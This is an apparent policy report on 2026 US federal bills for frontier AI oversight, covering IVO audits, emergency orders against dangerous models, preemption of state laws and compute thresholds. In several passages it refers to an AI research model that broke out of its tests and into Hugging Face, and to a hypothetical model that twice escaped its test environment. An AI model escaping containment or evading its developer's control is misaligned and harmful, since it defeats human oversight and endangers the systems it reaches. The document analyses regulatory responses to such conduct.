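CSET argued in 2024 that relying on existing agencies was the most effective approach, at least in the near term. Nearly every sector that might use AI already has a regulator that knows the sector and can act sooner than Congress. The FAA, for example, already knows what a pilot can do in four seconds, which a new AI agency would have to learn. The argument works well for aviation and for clinical tools that count as medical devices, but badly for hiring, where the existing agency knows the subject but has no power to review the software and has been told not to use some of the powers it has.

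The Institute for Law & AI defines oversight as tracking and licensing the hardware, creation and spread of frontier models, and concludes that a robust version would almost certainly need new legislation. Such oversight is compatible with letting the FAA regulate AI in cockpits. The main dispute is over how much of the danger comes from a model itself and how much from the way people use it.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), by one of the institute's researchers, adds that the federal government will have to respond if AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, and that it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months. Bullock therefore thinks a modest law is worth having early because it gives officials practice. He also wants federal rules on auditors' licenses and conflicts of interest. But he concedes that the Commerce Department might not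 make such a law a priority, in which case Congress would have created another unused power.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, looks to FDA as a model. It argues that FDA is effective because a company cannot sell a drug without the agency's permission, whereas fines are a minor expense for the largest technology firms. It would also consider other FDA powers, such as banning people from the industry for falsifying records. The institute acknowledges that the AI market is hard to define, since counting every company that develops AI for its own use would include Walmart. It also warns that an agency can grow too close to the companies that fund it, and cites an estimate that industry fees pay for 65% of FDA's work.

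A review required only before sale would have missed OpenAI's research model, which was never for sale. FDA's control over clinical trials is a closer parallel, because a company generally needs FDA's permission to try a high-risk device on patients, long before it asks to sell one. A similar rule for AI would require approval of the containment for a dangerous test rather than of the finished model. That is a narrower task, and security engineers probably already know how to check containment.

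Industry-minded critics doubt that any of this is needed. When Goodman's report came out, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that voluntary frameworks adapt faster and that American companies should hire developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers" (ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024)). After the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. Klonick (2026) raises a different objection in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, arguing that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

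Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the breach better than a cynic would have expected. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and published its findings a week later. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, delayed some training and let METR and Redwood Research investigate. No law required any of these steps. But the consumer group Public Citizen, in *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), can reasonably reply that the same voluntary system had allowed the tests to go wrong. The system also discourages disclosure, because a company that publishes a detailed account attracts more scrutiny than one that publishes nothing.

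### Evidence that would decide between them

The most useful evidence would be a count of serious AI incidents by where they began. If nearly all came from particular uses, such as triage with a badly tested tool, CSET's approach would look right and Congress could concentrate on closing the gaps in each sector. If many began inside developers, or if one fault in a model caused trouble in several sectors at once, the case for a law about the models themselves would be much stronger. The 2026 incidents support that case, but they came from a few companies in one kind of test, and the companies chose what to disclose.

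A second open question is whether tests before release predict what happens afterwards. Researchers could find out by comparing models' test results with their later records. If models that did badly on the tests went on to cause more harm, a checkpoint like FDA's would be worth a long delay. If the results predicted little, the checkpoint would mostly add cost, and Congress would do better to require containment, monitoring and quick reporting.

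The case for voluntary rules depends on whether companies keep their promises when that means giving something up. The White House accord will be an early test. Hiring auditors by the end of December is easy. Much stronger evidence would be a company postponing a release because an auditor objected, or a year of outside checks that found no repeat of the summer's containment failures. The burden that concerns Omaar can also be measured, in staff time and weeks of delay.

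Most of this evidence is in the developers' own records. The FTC could request some of it now by asking every frontier developer about containment failures under its study power, which it has already used to examine companion chatbots.

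## How the bills of 2026 would create new powers

Congress had enacted none of the year's bills on frontier AI by December 5, 2026. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Department require outside assessments of the largest developers and order any frontier developer to stop using or releasing a dangerous model. No agency clearly has either power today. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan.

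On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of her July bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July bill stays unchanged unless a committee or the House adopts the update.

### Who the July bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

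A frontier developer is any company that has trained such a model or started to. Two higher tiers depend on money, and the bill counts the total for a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the day of its release; report critical safety incidents |
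| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with Commerce; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

Larger developers must also meet all the requirements for smaller ones. A company must exceed both amounts to move up a tier, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a research model but had nothing to sell would stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to produce a safety framework, undergo an audit or report regularly on internal use.

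The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

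Developers would not need approval before releasing a model. Large developers would have to register, but this would mostly involve naming their owners and contacts and paying a fee. The bill does not authorize Commerce to refuse registration because a model looks dangerous.

### What an IVO would check

The annual auditor of a large developer checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass every year, since it chooses its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks by rule.

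An IVO assesses whether the developer's framework is good enough and whether the developer carries it out well enough. The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models that only the developer uses. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and Commerce at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any faults, and the IVO has another seven days to evaluate that explanation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

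An IVO must judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO thought a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that would kill 10,000 people, an average of 10 deaths. The model might still pass if it seemed likely to speed up a drug that would save 100 lives. The bill sets no ceiling on the chance of a catastrophe, whereas the FAA limits the chance of a catastrophic failure however useful the airplane is. The bill also doesn't say how an IVO should estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

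Each IVO proposes its own tests and methods when it applies for a license, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. That makes sense while methods are immature, but two IVOs could hold similar companies to different standards.

The bill penalizes a developer that fails to answer an IVO's recommendations, but it does not clearly require the developer to adopt them. Commerce's rules might add that duty. Otherwise, the main pressure to adopt them would come from publication and the threat of an emergency order.

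### From a finding to an emergency order

Suppose an IVO finds that a very large developer's research model can take over the control systems of power plants, and that it has twice escaped its test environment. The developer uses the model only internally. Under the July bill, events could go like this:

1. **Referral.** Once the IVO determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary has no deadline for responding and may decide to do nothing.
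2. **Provisional order, day 0.** On a preliminary determination, the Secretary can order the developer to stop using the model, or to use it only on computers with no outside connection. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. Committees in Congress get a copy within three days.
3. **Hearing, by day 40.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, though an official whom the Secretary chooses may run the hearing.
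4. **Final order, by day 45.** The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If the hearing has used all the time allowed, that leaves five days.
5. **Renewal, every 90 days.** A final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only on a new finding based on the facts at that point. Meanwhile, the developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

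If the Secretary lets the order lapse, the model can go back into use, and the Secretary would need materially different facts to issue a second provisional order. Congress chose the opposite default for new chemicals in 2016, barring their manufacture until the EPA has reviewed their risks.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. A model could therefore be out of use for 45 days before any judge could consider whether the facts justified the restriction. Anthropic's Fable was offline for 19 days in June, so that outage would have ended before ordinary court review was available. Commerce would at least have had to give its reasons and hold a hearing if Anthropic asked for one.

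Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it mostly a visibility bill "with a big stick attached". The Secretary can use this enforcement power against a frontier developer in any tier, without an IVO's referral.

The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, normally, later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone knowingly acting together with the developer, so it probably would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded published weights.

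The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to the June export-control letter, but it might not prevent a similar letter in the future. Commerce based the June letter partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and it could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

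### What would have changed in the summer of 2026

The July bill covers internal use, so it would have applied to OpenAI's research model before the attack on Hugging Face. It also requires reports of some near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out. A developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has lost control of a model or that someone has stolen its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

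Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report what its staff saw in late May only if it was a loss of control. The bill does not define that term, and a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that a few agents using a shared service in an unexpected way did not meet it.

The Secretary probably could not have stopped the tests even after receiving a report. An emergency order requires a present or impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the actual break-in fell far below that threshold. Commerce needed a smaller power, such as ordering OpenAI to isolate the test computers. The minimum rules for safety frameworks might supply one, because they must cover incident response and the security of weights "at a minimum", and the Under Secretary could try to add containment of tests. After *Loper Bright*, a developer would have a fair chance of persuading a judge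 that Congress had not authorized this addition. Congress could resolve the question by authorizing it in one sentence of the bill.

### The state laws behind the bill

Much of the July bill comes from state legislation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group.

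California's law, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold and much the same definition of catastrophic risk. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York shortened the 15-day deadline to 72 hours, and the July bill adopts New York's deadline.

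Under the July bill, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says this clause is aimed at laws like those three. The word "new" may cause trouble because a state could argue that it protects existing obligations.

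If the clause does displace the existing laws, it would leave gaps. It has no delayed start date, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. For several months, a developer might have no working duty to report incidents to anyone. Some companies covered by existing laws would remain exempt even after those deadlines. For example, a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $500 million on AI in three years must publish a framework in California, but it would fall below the July bill's spending threshold.

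States would keep their general laws and could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive developers' reports and sue under the federal law.

This is a retreat from earlier proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the July 2026 bill, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could displace all three frontier laws. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its treatment of state law would make it do more harm than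 good. The July 2026 bill would displace fewer kinds of law, but with no end date.

Supporters of a single national standard want to avoid what Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. The three state laws are not yet much of a patchwork, because their definitions are similar and a developer can meet most of their requirements with one document. The argument for a national standard would be stronger if a dozen states adopted different tests or demanded different auditors. For now, the only such laws in force are state laws.

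### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals

Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy take the opposite position on state law. They released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could add stricter rules.

The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more disclosure, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also give the government an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said developers should be able to show that they have done the necessary work before a system goes into wide use, and that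 outsiders should check it. This emphasizes the period before release more than the July bill does, since that bill doesn't require the IVO's schedule to match release dates. When the outline came out, Beyer said the three were still seeking advice from experts and committees.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and wanted a law to require them at every company. Someone who works on site has a better chance of noticing strange behavior than a reviewer who reads the records two months later. But monitors who share an office with developers for years may come to adopt their views, so a law would probably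 need to rotate them, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does with audit partners.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would need no license and the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The July bill lets the Secretary act at once and involves a judge later. After the June letter, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want the court to rule first. That would protect companies better against a mistaken or spiteful order, but officials might lose days in court while a dangerous model kept running. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

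Senators were working on a broader bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft with a duty of care, which would make developers legally responsible for taking reasonable precautions. Late that month, opponents in the Senate blocked a separate bill on government access to models 45 days before release.

| Proposal | Stage by December 5, 2026 | Power to stop a model | State laws |
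|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Introduced in the House | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk; courts review final orders | Displaces duties on developers in three areas |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Emergency power for a serious and immediate danger | Sets a minimum that states may exceed |
| Senate negotiators' draft | In negotiation in September | Government may block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
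| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, with changes promised | A court must first agree that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

Other members of Congress have proposed stronger or weaker measures than Obernolte's bill. On the day he introduced it, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The more modest Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Commerce Department's testing center to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors (Office of Rep. Whitesides).

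This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can introduce the same text again in the new Congress, but committees have to start over.

### Evaluators whom developers choose and pay

Very large developers would choose their own IVOs and presumably pay them. The same arrangement produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the July bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

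The bill would provide some protection against this by requiring the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on IVOs' funding. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one. An IVO could lose its license if it approved models that turned out to fall short. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. Fathom (2026), an organization that promotes independent verification, called the bill the most complete federal framework for it so far.

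The bill still has two weaknesses. It forbids a large developer to make payment for the annual audit depend on the result, but it leaves whether IVOs can be paid that way to Commerce's rules. It also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so an IVO that was merely careless would not be liable. Some protection is probably necessary, because few small organizations could buy insurance against a billion-dollar disaster. Congress could still have Commerce assign IVOs to developers or pay IVOs from a common fund, and neither change would require a new test of AI.

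A coalition of consumer, family and AI safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, raised a related objection in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). It asked that the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards, and that independent evaluation be compulsory. The July bill would make evaluation compulsory for the largest companies. It only partly meets the request for government standards, because developers would choose their own danger thresholds and IVOs would propose their own methods.

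### Computing power as a threshold

The number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in three years with an eighth as many, and the new model would fall outside the bill. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them, so Congress would have to pass another law to lower them.

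Counting operations is practical because a developer knows the figure before training ends and can check whether the law covers it. The White House's category, based on what a model can do, is closer to what matters, but a small developer cannot run the classified tests on its own model. A combination would probably work best, with the count as the ordinary trigger and a power to add a smaller model that did alarmingly well on a hacking or biology test. Letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold by rule would be a simpler improvement.

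### The wait before assessments begin

The July bill could take about two years to produce its first compulsory IVO report. If it became law on January 1, 2027, Commerce would have until June 30 to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have to hire an IVO within a year of the day Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. Even if Commerce licensed that IVO on June 30, developers could wait until the middle of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. Agencies also miss deadlines, and the bill does not say what happens if Commerce does.

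The early trouble with compulsory toy testing is a good reason for some of the delay. But a two-year wait for IVOs does not justify a one-year wait for annual audits of whether a company follows its own framework, since auditors can already do much of that work. From the day the bill became law, developers would have to submit their reports on new models and the Secretary could issue emergency orders.

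### Control of the emergency power

The Secretary of Commerce answers to the president, and so would the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary would appoint. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but could ignore the advice. A president in a dispute with a developer, as President Trump was with Anthropic in 2026, could therefore press for an order against the developer's models.

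The written finding, the notice to Congress and the court review would make such an order harder to sustain, but they would not prevent it for the first 45 days. They would do even less if the Secretary declined to act against a friendly company, and nobody could force the Secretary to act. State attorneys general who had signed up would receive the IVO's reports and might learn of the danger from them, but they could not issue an emergency order themselves.

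An independent commission would be the traditional answer, but the Supreme Court made that option much harder in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Requiring a judge's approval within a week of a provisional order would be a reasonable compromise between the July bill and Anthropic's draft. The Secretary could still act within hours, and the company would not have to wait a month and a half for an impartial hearing.

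### The burden on developers

The bill's sponsors answer complaints about red tape by pointing to the tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte, tying coverage to heavy spending on AI leaves smaller innovators free to build new technology. The figures mostly support this. A company at the bottom of the highest tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI. If its IVO kept 20 specialists working year-round at $500,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.3% of that spending.

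The larger burdens are harder to measure. An IVO would need many hours from the engineers a company can least spare, and each outsider with access to model secrets might leak them. The bill lets developers impose security rules on IVOs but requires those rules to be narrow.

The lowest tier has no financial minimum, so a university or small company that crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations would face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report an incident. Few such organizations could afford a training run that large, but more might reach the threshold by fine-tuning someone else's model, because the computing used to train the original can count toward the total under the bill.

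### Hiring, health advice and other uses

None of the July bill's new powers would help a job applicant rejected by biased software. Rejecting a résumé is not a catastrophic risk, so neither the auditor nor the IVO would have to examine it, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission still could not require tests under Title VII. States could continue to require employers to test such software for bias, because the bill displaces only laws about catastrophic risk.

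The definition can exclude widespread harm from a chatbot's health advice. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot gave the same wrong advice about chest pain to thousands of people over a year, and 200 of them died at home. That is four times the bill's casualty threshold, but the deaths did not come from a single incident, and the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control. The developer would have no duty under the bill to report the deaths, and the Secretary could not order it to withdraw the model. FDA might have no power either, if the developer had never offered the chatbot for medical use.

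Separate bills in Congress address a few particular uses of AI. One covers the safety case for driverless cars, and another would let the credit-union regulator examine suppliers. In June, Schiff and Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to require protective design features and parental settings in chatbots that children use (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). That bill would not help adults who ask a chatbot whether to call an ambulance.
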